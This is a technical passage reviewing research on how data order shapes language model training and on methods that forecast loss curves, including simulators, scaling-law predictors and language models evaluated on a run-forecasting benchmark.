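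In another experiment on Mano, Wang, Yang and colleagues resumed training from three points in a reference run. Each time, they moved 10 percentage points of the training data to expressions that the reference model had learned at a particular stage. This helped most when the reference model had learned those expressions around the point where training resumed. Expressions from much earlier or later stages made little difference. With well-chosen expressions, the model reached its target between 2.3 and 5.6 times as fast, mainly because it learned more of the test expressions earlier. The choice of data can therefore greatly change how fast a model learns while leaving the order of learning roughly the same.

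### The order in which skills emerge

*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares the order in which models of different sizes, designs and training data learn skills. It proposes the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis, which holds that skills emerge in a stable order during pretraining, with simple skills before the more complex ones built from them. The paper tests this on 91 tasks, 53 of them simple and 38 that combine simple operations. For example, one simple task turns "run" into "running", and a composite task turns "run" into "RUNNING".

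The paper describes nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, though its main table of correlations includes a tenth. A task counts as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy exceeds 80%. Across the 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between learning orders averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. It was 0.87 for Amber and Crystal, two 7-billion-parameter models trained on very different mixtures, one oriented towards natural language and the other towards code.

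The agreement between models depends on holding them all to the same accuracy threshold. With a threshold of 50% instead of 80%, the average correlation was still 0.86. When Liu, Sun and colleagues used a fixed fraction of each model's own best accuracy, the correlation fell to about 0.5. They suggest that a weak model can pass such a relative threshold without being able to do the task. But the absolute threshold may also inflate the agreement, since all the tasks a model never learns tie for last place, and two models that fail at the same hard tasks therefore agree on where to rank them. The evidence that simple skills come first is also mixed, since the composite task emerged before at least one of its components in 22 of 76 cases.

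Liu, Sun and colleagues also predicted how accuracy on a composite task would change over training, using its similarity to other tasks inside the model. They represented each task by a function vector, which averages the model's internal activations over prompts that it answers correctly. The prediction for composite task $c$ at step $t$ is

$$\hat{a}_c(t) = k_c^\top (K + \lambda I)^{-1} y_t$$

where $y_t$ lists the accuracies on the other tasks at that step, $K$ holds the similarities among those tasks, and $k_c$ holds their similarities to $c$. The result is a weighted sum of the other tasks' accuracies, with the same weights at every step.

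The test left out each of 26 composite tasks in turn and predicted accuracy on it from the other tasks. Depending on the model, the average $R^2$ was between 0.68 and 0.84, and the mean absolute error in accuracy was between 0.068 and 0.195 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the other tasks were all simple, the errors rose to between 0.19 and 0.32.

$R^2$ here is a squared correlation, so a curve of the right shape but the wrong height can still score well. For the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, using only simple tasks raised $R^2$ from 0.838 to 0.860 while the error more than doubled, from 0.099 to 0.242.

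The method can't forecast a future run because it needs the other tasks' accuracies at every step it predicts. The function vectors also come from correct answers, so the model must already be able to do the task. The paper doesn't compare its predictions with a simple average of the other composite tasks' curves. Still, the method predicts this well without any information about the curriculum.

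### The same text in a different order

None of these models saw the same examples in deliberately different orders. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) compared different orders of natural text by training Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters on the same 300 billion tokens, either shuffled or sorted. One sorted order began with text that had little variety in its verbs, and the others were based on word frequency and on the age at which people typically learn the words.

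The 14-million-parameter runs went through the same five training phases in the same sequence under every data order, according to a statistical model fitted to them, although the time spent in each phase differed. These phases are a coarse summary, and some individual skills changed considerably with the order. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, sorting the data by verb variety raised accuracy on one type of question by about 9 percentage points on average, but not in the largest of these models. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on superlative quantifiers, such as "at most", by about 14 points. Reversing the verb-variety order removed much of its accuracy advantage in a small model.

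Sorting the texts also changed the point in training at which the models saw code, web pages and scientific abstracts, and a text's position determined the learning rate used to train on it. Elgaar and Amiri therefore can't attribute these effects to the language scores alone. A developer choosing an order would get these effects whatever their cause, but most of the measured differences shrank as the models grew.

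Random reshuffling seems to change the order of learning less. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, estimated how far each example moved a model towards its final parameters. They compared runs of a 160-million-parameter model that differed only in data order with runs that differed only in initial parameters. In both sets, scientific and technical texts became more influential later in training. The patterns varied somewhat more between runs with different data orders than between runs with different initial parameters.

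Fine-tuning can be more sensitive to the position of particular examples. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) studies how strongly a model memorises canaries, artificial secrets planted in its training data. Moving a group of auxiliary examples from after the canaries to before them increased memorisation in 86% of 192 paired measurements, though the canaries themselves did not move.

### A task the network learned only in a repeated order

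The most extreme result comes from *The Order Is The Message*. A two-layer transformer was trained to add modulo 9,973 on 300,000 pairs of numbers, about 0.3% of all possible pairs. Four kinds of run used the same pairs, each once per epoch, with the same initial parameters and optimiser.

| Order of the training pairs | Test accuracy | Epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Stride: sorted by the first number's remainder after division by 99 | 99.5% | 487 |
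| One random order, repeated every epoch | 99.5% | 659 |
| A new random order every epoch | 0.30% | 5,000 |
| Sorted by the correct answer | 0.01% | 5,000 |

Guessing would give 0.01%. With fresh shuffling, the network memorised the training pairs but did not learn to add new ones.

The proposed mechanism starts from the same interaction between gradients and curvature that makes two training steps depend on their order. If a step on batch A comes first, the gradient of batch B becomes approximately

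$$\nabla L_B(\theta - \eta \nabla L_A) \approx \nabla L_B(\theta) - \eta H_B \nabla L_A$$

where the gradients and curvature on the right are all evaluated at $\theta$. The last term depends on which batch came before B. Under fresh shuffling, it points in a different direction each epoch and mostly cancels out. If the order repeats, B always follows the same batch, so the small pushes can add up. Over 400 epochs, 400 equal pushes in one direction move the parameters 400 times as far as one push, while pushes in random directions move them only about 20 times as far.

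The paper measures the effect of order by comparing the average gradient over an epoch with the average gradients from three shuffled epochs that start from the same parameters. The part that differed made up 83–89% of the gradient's length under all four orders, so its size alone can't explain the results. The paper attributes them to whether this part stays consistent between epochs and points in a useful direction. Sorting by answer produced a strong effect, but about 70% of the gradients from consecutive epochs pointed against each other.

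The network's internal representation is more direct evidence that it picked up the order. Networks can solve modular addition by placing numbers around circles, and the frequency is how many times the full range of numbers goes around. In the stride runs, the strongest frequency was 101 with all six random seeds, although one of those networks never fully learned the task. The number 101 is 9,973 divided by the stride of 99, rounded to a whole number, and no single training pair contains information about that stride.

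However, the stride could have affected the network through the contents of each batch as well as the sequence of batches. Each number comes first in about 30 training pairs, so a batch of 256 contains about nine different first numbers, mostly 99 apart. At frequency 101, a step of 99 goes around the circle 1.003 times, so all nine land at almost the same place. The paper doesn't distinguish between the two effects, but keeping the same batches and shuffling their order every epoch would separate them.

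The result may also be unusual. The paper tested fresh shuffling with only one seed at the modulus of 9,973. It notes that almost any repeated order carries useful frequencies in modular arithmetic, which may not be true of other tasks. With a much smaller modulus, 97, and about a quarter of all pairs for training, order mattered little, as both repeated orders took 230 epochs on average and fresh shuffling took 253. Pretraining often uses each text only once, so pushes from a repeated order cannot build up over hundreds of epochs.

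### Why fixed effects cannot reproduce it

A simulator that assigns each example a fixed additive influence must predict the same loss for all four orders at the end of every epoch, because each run has used every example equally often. Simfluence-Linear can predict different losses for different orders, but it still can't explain why repeating a random order helps. With one example per batch, its equation turns a loss $L$ at the start of an epoch into

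$$P L + Q(\pi)$$

at the end. $P$ is the product of all the $A_i$, so it doesn't depend on the order, while $Q$ depends on the order $\pi$. After $E$ epochs in the same order, the predicted loss is

$$P^E L_0 + (1 + P + \dots + P^{E-1})\,Q(\pi)$$

With fresh shuffling, each epoch has its own value of $Q$. Averaged over all possible random orders, the simulator's predictions for fresh shuffling and for a repeated random order are identical, whatever values it has learned for $A_i$ and $B_i$. In the real experiment, all six networks trained with a repeated random order learned the task within 700 epochs, but the one with fresh shuffling had not learned it after 5,000. In batches of 256, $P$ would also depend on which examples share a batch, so the two averages could differ slightly. But in the equation, only the current loss still carries over from one epoch to the next, whereas in the real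 network, all the parameters carry over, along with the small changes that have accumulated in them.

The equation also has trouble with the S-shaped curves that Wang, Yang and colleagues found. When the data is well shuffled, the equation's average predicted change is a linear function of the current loss. In an S-shaped curve, the loss barely changes at the high and low levels but falls rapidly in between. A linear function that is close to zero at both levels is also close to zero between them, so it can't produce the rapid fall.

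### A baseline that ignores the curriculum

These results suggest a stricter baseline than persistence. A developer can use past runs to find each test example's median learning time and its typical losses before and after learning, then predict the same loss curve for every new run. If a simulator can't beat this baseline, its results don't show that using the curriculum improves its predictions.

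Suppose the loss on a test example falls abruptly from 3 to 1 at step 240 of a 400-step run, and in past runs it usually fell at step 200. Each score below is 1 minus the ratio of a forecast's mean absolute error to the comparison forecast's.

| Forecast | Predicted step of the fall | Mean absolute error | Score against persistence | Score against usual learning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Never | 0.80 | 0 | −3 |
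| Usual learning time | 200 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Simulator | 230 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.75 |

Predicting the usual learning time scores 0.75 against persistence without using the new run's curriculum. Like an average of past loss curves, this prediction could also give a high rank correlation within a run.

If the held-out runs are all random shuffles of one pool, as they were for Simfluence, the usual learning times may be nearly right, so even a good simulator could improve on them only slightly. It could improve on them more when the orders are less typical. In the modular addition task, a baseline fitted only to freshly shuffled runs would predict that the network never learns, which is completely wrong for a repeated order.

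Some of the baseline's error comes from differences in initial parameters, which a simulator can't predict from the curriculum. A developer can estimate this part by repeating one curriculum with several sets of initial parameters, then compare it with the variation between runs that start from the same parameters but use different curricula. If the two are about equal, even a perfect simulator could improve only a little on the usual learning times.

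## Language models and trained predictors that forecast runs from logs

A developer can also wait until a run has started and forecast the rest from the early part of its loss curve, which already reflects the run's initial parameters. Several recent forecasters use this early part, the run's settings, or both. Unlike Simfluence, they predict an aggregate curve, such as training loss or benchmark accuracy, and don't take an arbitrary sequence of training examples as input.

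### Forecasts from the curve, the settings or the model's current state

Adriaensen, Müller and colleagues (2023) introduced LC-PFN in *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks*. It uses only the observed part of a curve. LC-PFN is a transformer that learned from millions of artificial curves of the form

$$y_t = w_1 f_1(t) + w_2 f_2(t) + w_3 f_3(t) + \varepsilon_t$$

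where the $f_k$ are three kinds of smooth growth curve with random parameters, the $w_k$ are random weights, and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. One of the three is the power law $c - a t^{-\alpha}$. In training, the network received the start of an artificial curve and learned to predict a probability distribution for each later value. It treats a real curve in the same way, after flipping it if lower values are better. Two runs with the same beginning get the same forecast, even if the developer plans to change the data or the learning rate in only one of them.

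Zhang, Wen and Ma (2026) take the opposite approach in *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz*. Their predictor, NCPL, uses the settings of a run and none of its curve. They first fit a standard scaling law, which predicts the final loss from the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

$$\hat{\ell}(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

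The other letters are fitted constants. A fine-tuned language model with 1.7 billion parameters then takes the full list of settings, including the optimiser, learning-rate schedule, weight decay and batch size, and predicts how far the actual loss will be from $\hat{\ell}$. For one run in the data, the true difference is 0.0235, meaning that the final loss was slightly above the scaling law's prediction. A second version predicts the loss at any chosen step. It computes each prediction separately, so errors don't build up from step to step as they do in Simfluence.

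Zhang and colleagues fitted NCPL to 3,225 pretraining runs from two open projects and tested it on 1,109 runs of larger models. Its mean absolute error was 0.017 on one project and 0.022 on the other, compared with 0.024 and 0.044 for the scaling law. The scaling law is a weak baseline, since it ignores most of the settings and they fitted it only to the best run for each combination of $N$ and $D$. Still, NCPL can learn how a learning-rate schedule affects the loss, which Simfluence can't. The logs cover just two pretraining datasets. NCPL's only inputs about the data are the amount and a label for the project the run came from, so it gives the same forecast for every order of the same data.

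NeuNeu, from *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), forecasts accuracy on benchmark tasks from the accuracies measured so far and the amount of computation between measurements. For example, if accuracy rose from 0.5 to 0.6 over one unit of computation, it can forecast the accuracy five units later. NeuNeu also receives the probabilities that the model currently gives to 256,000 tokens of validation text. Averaging the losses on these tokens would discard information. Two tokens with losses of 0.1 and 3.9 have the same average as two with losses of 2, but in the first case the model has learned one token well and the other hardly at all.

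Hu and colleagues trained NeuNeu on 144 pretraining runs, covering 24 datasets and six model sizes. After observing the first fifth of a new run, it predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with a mean absolute error of 1.99 percentage points. A logistic curve fitted to each task had an error of 3.56 points, even though it received the true validation loss at every future checkpoint. About 90% of the improvement came from using a neural network on the past accuracies, and the rest came from the token probabilities. Given the beginnings of two runs, NeuNeu correctly predicted which would end with the higher accuracy 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic curve. Hu and colleagues did not include a persistence baseline, so it is unclear how often the run that was ahead at the start stayed ahead.

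### The Tea Leaves benchmark

Zhao and colleagues compared these approaches with general-purpose language models on a benchmark called Tea Leaves. It contains 682 real runs, with 150 each from pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and 232 that members of the public uploaded to Hugging Face. Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores, called rewards, for its own outputs, so most of the curves from those runs show the average reward.

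A language model receives the first 20% of the curve, the settings, a description of the experiment and excerpts from the training code. For pretraining and fine-tuning runs, this first 20% consists of ten averages, each covering 2% of the run. The model predicts the curve's value at eight later points, from 30% of the run to the end.

In one of the pretraining runs, the loss was 6.79 at the 20% mark and 5.14 at the end. Forecasting 6.79 for all eight points gives a mean absolute error of 1.24. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had an error of 0.045, so its skill score was 1 − 0.045/1.24, or 0.96. With only the curve as input, its error was 0.58 and its score was 0.53.

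Zhao and colleagues combine runs by taking the geometric mean of the error ratios, so a forecaster can have a respectable score and still be worse than persistence on some runs. Suppose a forecaster has an error of 0.05 on one run and 0.30 on another, while persistence has 0.20 on both. The ratios are 0.25 and 1.5, their geometric mean is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 1.5} = 0.61$, and the skill score is 0.39. The forecaster's total error is 0.35, only 12.5% lower than persistence's 0.40.

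The table gives skill scores for five of the forecasters.

| Forecaster | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Public uploads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| LC-PFN | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| NCPL, retrained | 0.43 | −0.04 | −0.05 | −0.17 |
| NeuNeu without token probabilities | 0.35 | 0.15 | not tested | not tested |

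Zhao and colleagues adapted NCPL to take the beginning of the curve as input, and they trained their version of NeuNeu on 89 runs to predict loss instead of accuracy. The low scores for NCPL and NeuNeu are therefore not a fair test of the published systems.

On the loss curves from pretraining and fine-tuning together, GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI, scored 0.66, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.65 and LC-PFN scored 0.62. The leads over LC-PFN could be due to chance. The two language models were given information about the experiment and LC-PFN was not, so the beginning of a smooth loss curve seems to contain most of what any of these forecasters can use. From the curve alone, Claude Opus 5 scored higher, at 0.71, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower, at 0.61.

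The language models had a clear advantage on reward curves, which are so noisy that persistence is hard to beat. On these curves, giving Claude Opus 5 the settings, description and code raised its score from 0.33 to 0.43. The same information reduced its error by about a third on pretraining runs where the learning rate was still rising for at least half of the observed part, probably because the early curve is a poor guide to what happens after the learning rate peaks.

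All the methods did much worse on the public uploads, which had a median of seven logged points in each 2% of the run, compared with 59 in the other sets. Zhao and colleagues thinned the well-logged curves to the same density and added similar noise. This made even the best smooth curve fitted in hindsight less accurate, and accounted for 95% of the difference in its accuracy between the two groups. Sparse logs seem to be a bigger problem than poor documentation, since removing identifying details or adding information from the model pages barely changed the errors.

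No method reliably warned of failures such as a collapse in reward or a permanent jump in loss. When the data they saw ended 2% of the run's length before the failure, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each rated a failing run as riskier than a healthy one 73% of the time. When it ended 10% before, this fell to 67% and 61%, respectively. When allowed one false alarm per five healthy runs, the language models caught 22% to 36% of failures, and a set of decision trees using simple curve statistics caught 41%. One rule caught 51%, but it used the same measurement that Zhao and colleagues used to label many of the failures.

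### Forecasting before the run starts

Unlike Simfluence's predictions, the forecasts scored above require training a fifth of the run first. Zhao and colleagues also varied how much of the curve was provided for 100 of the loss curves. With 10% of the run, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 still scored 0.54 and 0.51, but LC-PFN fell to 0.18. With none of the curve, GPT-5.6 Sol's error was 32% higher than that from repeating the value at the 20% mark. Claude Opus 5's was 57% higher, slightly worse than using the average curve of past runs from the same source.

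The models were better at predicting which runs would end with a lower loss. On separate questions with no observed curve, GPT-5.6 Sol's predicted final losses had rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.82 with the true ones, across 20 runs from each source. Unlike Simfluence's, these correlations compare different runs, but the runs differ in things like model size and length of training, which makes them easier to rank than shuffles of the same examples.

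### Learning from past runs

A predictor can score much better if it has data from other runs in the test run's sweep, a set of runs that differ only in a few settings such as the learning rate. One simple method finds the five past runs with the most similar early curves and averages how they continued. It scored 0.85 on loss curves with runs from the same sweep and 0.57 without them. NCPL fell from 0.79 to 0.28, though Zhao and colleagues attribute some of its variation to randomness in training. Simfluence might similarly lose accuracy on runs unlike those used to fit it.

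Past runs from other sweeps also help. Zhao and colleagues built a database of 1,726 runs and, for each test run, gave GPT-5.6 Sol the three runs with the most similar settings, excluding any from the same sweep. This cut the model's error on loss curves by 39%. Three random runs from the database made almost no difference, and a database of 17 runs cut error by only 10%, which could be chance. The examples sometimes made forecasts worse, more than doubling the error on 11% to 16% of the questions.

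Predictors that aren't language models can also benefit from these examples. FT-PFN, a relative of LC-PFN that can use the curves and settings of other runs, scored 0.82 with the same three neighbours, compared with 0.80 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Letting the language models write code or search the literature helped much less than the examples did. It changed their skill scores by at most 0.11, sometimes for the worse, and cost 2 to 18 times as much as a single answer.

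Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned small open models to forecast runs. These models take the beginning of a curve, the settings and a short description, and predict each later value as a ratio to the last observed one. After training on 8,727 public runs, a model with 9 billion parameters scored 0.73 on pretraining and 0.71 on fine-tuning, about as well as the best general-purpose language models. On reinforcement learning it scored −0.32, worse than persistence. The training set had about 25 times as many runs as GPTDynamics, but Simfluence could not learn from it because each record contains only settings, text and a curve, not a list of the examples used at each step.

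Some of the training runs are loosely related to test runs, so later runs provide a cleaner test. On 129 runs that new owners created after the test sets were fixed, a 2-billion-parameter version scored 0.72, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.74, and an ordinary regression with decision trees scored 0.76. Forecasting loss curves from past runs evidently doesn't require much understanding of language.

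### Do the forecasts respond to the settings?

Predicting the effect of a change requires more than continuing a curve. To test language models on this, Zhao and colleagues showed them two completed curves from the same sweep and two lists of settings, and asked which settings had produced which curve. Five of the nine models were right 82% to 86% of the time, and three did no better than guessing.

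The models made little use of this knowledge when they forecast. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the beginning of one run with the settings of another, then measured how much its forecast changed. On loss curves, the change was 14% of the actual gap between the two runs. When the model saw no curve, the change was 106% of the gap, but across all kinds of run it was in the right direction for only 68% of pairs. Forecasts from the first 20% of a run matched curves to the right settings 49% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 47% for Claude Opus 5, compared with 50% for guessing.

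Replacing a run's settings, description and code with those of another run from the same source barely changed the average error. The extra text may help mainly by indicating what kind of run it is. If so, a model could have a high skill score and still be unable to predict the effect of changing one setting.

### A change that the curve does not yet show

In a more direct test, Zhao and colleagues trained 72 copies of a language model with 124 million parameters for 500 steps each. The runs used three learning rates, two lengths for the final period in which the learning rate falls, and six random seeds. In half of the runs, the training program stopped updating the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model, after step 150. The forecasters saw only the first 100 steps.

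In 36 pairs of runs, both runs had the same initial parameters and data order and differed only in whether the embeddings were frozen. Freezing raised the final loss in every pair, by 0.116 on average. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 received a description of each run and correctly predicted which would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs. Choosing the run with the lower loss at step 100 was right for 46% of pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol also estimated the size of the effect well, predicting 0.098.

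A forecaster could get a perfect score more easily by always assuming that the change in the description would do harm. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained another 72 runs in which a change could also help. Some of these runs froze the embeddings at step 50, and some of those unfroze them at step 150, which lowered the final loss. The table shows how often GPT-5.6 Sol picked the better run, with 18 pairs in each column.

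| Information given | Freezing or no change | Unfreezing or staying frozen | Freezing or unfreezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 steps | 53% | 50% | 0% |
| First 100 steps and settings | 50% | 44% | 0% |
| First 100 steps, settings and description | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rule that any described change does harm | 100% | 0% | does not apply |

In the last column, the run that was behind at step 100 always finished ahead. GPT-5.6 Sol got all of these pairs wrong when given only the curve and settings, but all of them right when it also had the descriptions. Claude Opus 5 with descriptions was right on 35 of the 36 pairs in the first two columns and all 18 in the last. These results show that a language model can predict the direction of a future change even when the current curve suggests the opposite, which LC-PFN can't do. But both sweeps used the same small model and the same mechanism,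 and even the smallest average effect was about eleven times the variation between random seeds.

The models were less reliable at predicting the effect of the learning rate schedule. In the first sweep, the learning rate fell over either the last 20% or the last 60% of the run. The longer fall lowered the final loss by 0.011 on average, but GPT-5.6 Sol predicted an increase of about 0.09. When given descriptions, GPT-5.6 Sol picked the better run in 45% of the pairs whose final losses clearly differed, while Claude Opus 5 was right in 73%.

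GPT-5.6 Sol identified the harm from freezing in all 36 pairs when it was given the training scripts and asked to choose between two runs. But when it forecast each run separately from the same scripts, it predicted on average that freezing would lower the loss by 0.059. A developer comparing two plans should probably ask a language model to compare them directly instead of subtracting one forecast from another.

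Zhao and colleagues also tested whether using forecasts to choose which runs to continue could save computation. In ten pretraining sweeps, GPT-5.6 Sol predicted every run's final loss from its first 20%, and they continued only the run with the lowest predicted loss in each sweep. On average, the gap between that run's final loss and the best in its sweep was at most 1% of the sweep's range of losses. Continuing the runs with the lowest loss so far would have required more runs to reach the same quality, so the forecasts saved 33.5% of the training budget in one group of sweeps and 42.6% in the other. For fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the forecasts did not improve on choosing the current leaders, and no forecaster was significantly better than persistence in any group.

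### Runs that differ in their data

The freezing experiments are a good model for a test of data order, since the developer could change the order and hold everything else fixed. But neither sweep varied the data. The collection of past runs that Zhao and colleagues used for retrieval also contains no controlled sweep of data mixtures, so a language model searching it would find no pairs of runs that differ only in their mixture.

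NeuNeu has been used with the widest range of datasets. Hu and colleagues left all runs on C4, a collection of web text, out of its training data, and it still predicted accuracy in those runs better than the other methods they tested. However, NeuNeu's input doesn't identify the dataset, so it can only infer the effect of the data from the accuracies and token probabilities at the beginning of the run.

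This works when the dataset stays the same throughout a run, but not when it changes later. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to add maths texts halfway through a run or save them for the last quarter. With the same random seed, the two runs would be identical at the 20% mark, so LC-PFN and NeuNeu would make the same forecast for both. NCPL would too, because its inputs don't include the data schedule. A language model could at least take a description of each plan as input, as it did with the frozen embeddings. But which plan is better can depend on the learning-rate schedule, and GPT-5.6 Sol mispredicted its effect even when the data stayed the same.

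## What prediction errors show about training

Small errors build up in free-running simulation, so a simulated run can end far from the real one even if the simulator is nearly right at every step. A developer has to allow for this before drawing conclusions about training from a large error.

### How small errors build up

Let $e_t = \hat{L}_t - L_t$ be the free-running error after step $t$. Let $r_t$ be the one-step error, which is how far the simulator would miss if it started from the true loss at the previous step:

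$$r_t = \alpha_t L_{t-1} + \beta_t - L_t$$

In free running, the prediction is $\hat{L}_t = \alpha_t \hat{L}_{t-1} + \beta_t$. Replacing $\hat{L}_{t-1}$ with $L_{t-1} + e_{t-1}$ and subtracting $L_t$ from both sides gives

$$e_t = \alpha_t e_{t-1} + r_t, \qquad e_0 = 0$$

Each step multiplies the old error by $\alpha_t$ and adds a new one. If $\alpha$ and the one-step error $r$ are the same at every step, the error after $T$ steps is $r(1-\alpha^T)/(1-\alpha)$, or $rT$ when $\alpha$ is 1. The table gives this error for 64 steps, the length of the COPA and RTE runs in the Simfluence experiments. The last column gives the root-mean-square error when each one-step error is equally likely to be too high or too low.

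| $\alpha$ at every step | Final error if $r_t$ is always +0.01 | Typical final error if $r_t$ is +0.01 or −0.01 at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| 1.02 | 1.28 | 0.17 |

The mean squared one-step error is 0.0001 in all six cases, but the final errors differ by a factor of more than 25. A large free-running error may therefore come from small, steady one-step errors. With $\alpha$ at 0.98, a steady error of 0.025 per step would be enough to produce a final error of 0.9, about the size of Simfluence-Linear's root-mean-square error on RTE with IA3.

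A developer can check for a steady one-step error without any new training, by giving the simulator the true previous losses from a held-out run and averaging its one-step errors. An average close to zero would rule out a steady error over the whole run. Guu et al. and Chai et al. report only free-running errors on held-out runs, so it is unclear how much of their simulators' error came from a steady one-step error accumulating.

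In Simfluence-Linear, the $B_i$ can shift all the predictions for a test question up or down together. Without the ridge penalty, the best fit therefore makes the one-step errors for that question average exactly zero over the fitting steps. If the one-step errors all had the same sign in a held-out run, the likely causes would be the penalty or some difference between that run and the runs used for fitting.

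The systems also differ in how far a developer can trace an error. With Simfluence and GPTfluence, the developer can measure the one-step error for every batch and see which examples came just before the predictions went wrong. FUT estimates the model's parameters, so the developer can also find the step at which the estimates move away from the real parameters. If a forecaster receives only the settings and the early loss curve, the developer can't link its errors to particular examples.

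### Differences between repeated runs

Some error would remain even with a perfect simulator, because two runs with the same curriculum can end differently. Suppose a developer trains twice on one curriculum and the losses on a test question are 1.0 and 1.2. Half the squared difference, 0.02, estimates the variance between runs. The average of this estimate over many questions gives the lowest mean squared error we could expect from any simulator that uses only the curriculum and the starting loss. One repeated run is enough for a rough figure, but neither Guu and colleagues nor Chai and colleagues report such a figure.

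Average pretraining loss varies little between runs. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.0027 across five runs of a 50-million-parameter model with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the initial parameters and the shuffling. In *Straight to Zero*, Bergsma and colleagues also found very little variation among five runs of a 111-million-parameter model. The exception was a constant learning rate at the highest value they tried, where the loss sometimes spiked and did not fully recover.

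*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) separates the seed's effect on the initial parameters from its effect on the data order, using five runs of a 300-million-parameter model for each condition. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the initial parameters varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied. If the two sources were independent and their effects added up, varying both would have given about 0.0105. Five runs give only a rough estimate, but *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) found a similar pattern in thousands of runs of an image classifier. After 64 epochs, varying only the initial parameters gave a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.158 percentage points. Also varying the data order and the random changes to the images gave 0.160.

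A likely explanation is that long training amplifies any small difference until the runs are about as far apart as they would be with different seeds. If so, much of the variation between random shuffles has little to do with what the examples teach. Any other small disturbance would have produced it, and a simulator could predict it only by tracking the parameters almost exactly. This is an inference from the standard deviations. It applies only to random shuffles, since deliberately sorted data can have much larger effects.

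*The FID Lottery* (2026) found a different pattern in image generators. Changing only the data order produced about half as much variation in image quality as changing every source of randomness. Most of the runs that changed only the data order gave nearly identical results, and a few bad runs that looked like training failures caused most of the variation. The paper also reports a control in which a model was retrained 24 times with the same initial parameters, data order and training noise, leaving only the tiny rounding differences that arise when several processors add numbers in varying order. A developer could copy this control to measure a simulator's lowest possible error.

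Simfluence and GPTfluence predict the loss on single examples, which varies much more between runs than the average loss over many texts. If the loss on each of 10,000 tokens varied independently between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average loss would have a standard deviation of only 0.003.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, provide the best data on this for language models. They trained 45 new Pythia models, with nine new seeds for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and compared them with the five originals. Models of the same size had similar accuracy, apart from two 410-million-parameter runs whose loss spiked. But they often chose different answers. Agreement between models was about 0.5 for most of training, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On questions with four equally popular options, that would mean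 giving the same answer about 62% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

Changing the seed in PolyPythias changes the contents of the training sequences as well as their order, because the training code shuffles whole documents before joining them into fixed-length sequences. This probably also applies to the additional 160-million-parameter runs that vary only the data seed. Elgaar and Amiri kept the sequences the same and changed only their order, so their runs are a cleaner source of logs for a simulator.

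*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much next-token probabilities differed between PolyPythias models. The models became more alike between steps 16 and 256, when they were mostly learning how common each word is. They then moved sharply apart until about step 2,000, as they began to use context, even though their average loss kept falling. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. For rare tokens, the models ended further apart than before training. A test example that depends on a rare name is therefore likely to be harder to simulate than one of common words.

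Fine-tuning results can vary more. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports accuracy over five seeds with standard deviations of 4.3 percentage points on a version of RTE and 3.6 on COPA (given as variances of 18.22 and 12.83). Guu and colleagues used both tasks, but with other models, so these figures don't set a limit for Simfluence. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) trained models with every combination of several data orders and several sets of initial parameters for the final classification layer. Data order and initial parameters produced similar amounts of variation. The models in the Simfluence experiments generate their answers as text and have no such layer, so initial parameters should matter less for them.

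This variation also affects the direct test of order, in which a developer trains a model on the same examples in two orders. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes rerunning the same fine-tuning recipe with new seeds as the control for judging any measured effect. In its experiments, the variance between training runs was about twice the variance due to the limited number of test questions. A developer who runs each order only once could easily mistake chance variation for an effect of order.

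*Signal and Noise* (2025) measures the variation due to data order by averaging each run's scores over its last few checkpoints and then comparing runs. The averaging removes short-term fluctuations, which is useful for comparing final models. But a simulator's all-steps error includes those fluctuations, so a developer estimating the lowest possible error should use the unsmoothed losses.

### Equal losses in different models

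Simfluence-Linear and the main version of GPTfluence summarise a run so far by its current loss on one test example. That loss alone isn't enough to predict the next one. Suppose a model has two parameters, $u$ and $v$, and its test loss is $u^2 + v^2$. If training on a certain example halves $u$ and leaves $v$ unchanged, the loss falls by $\frac{3}{4}u^2$, which can differ between runs with the same current loss.

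| Parameters before the step | Loss before | Parameters after the step | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u = 1$, $v = 0$ | 1 | $u = 0.5$, $v = 0$ | 0.25 |
| $u = 0$, $v = 1$ | 1 | $u = 0$, $v = 1$ | 1 |

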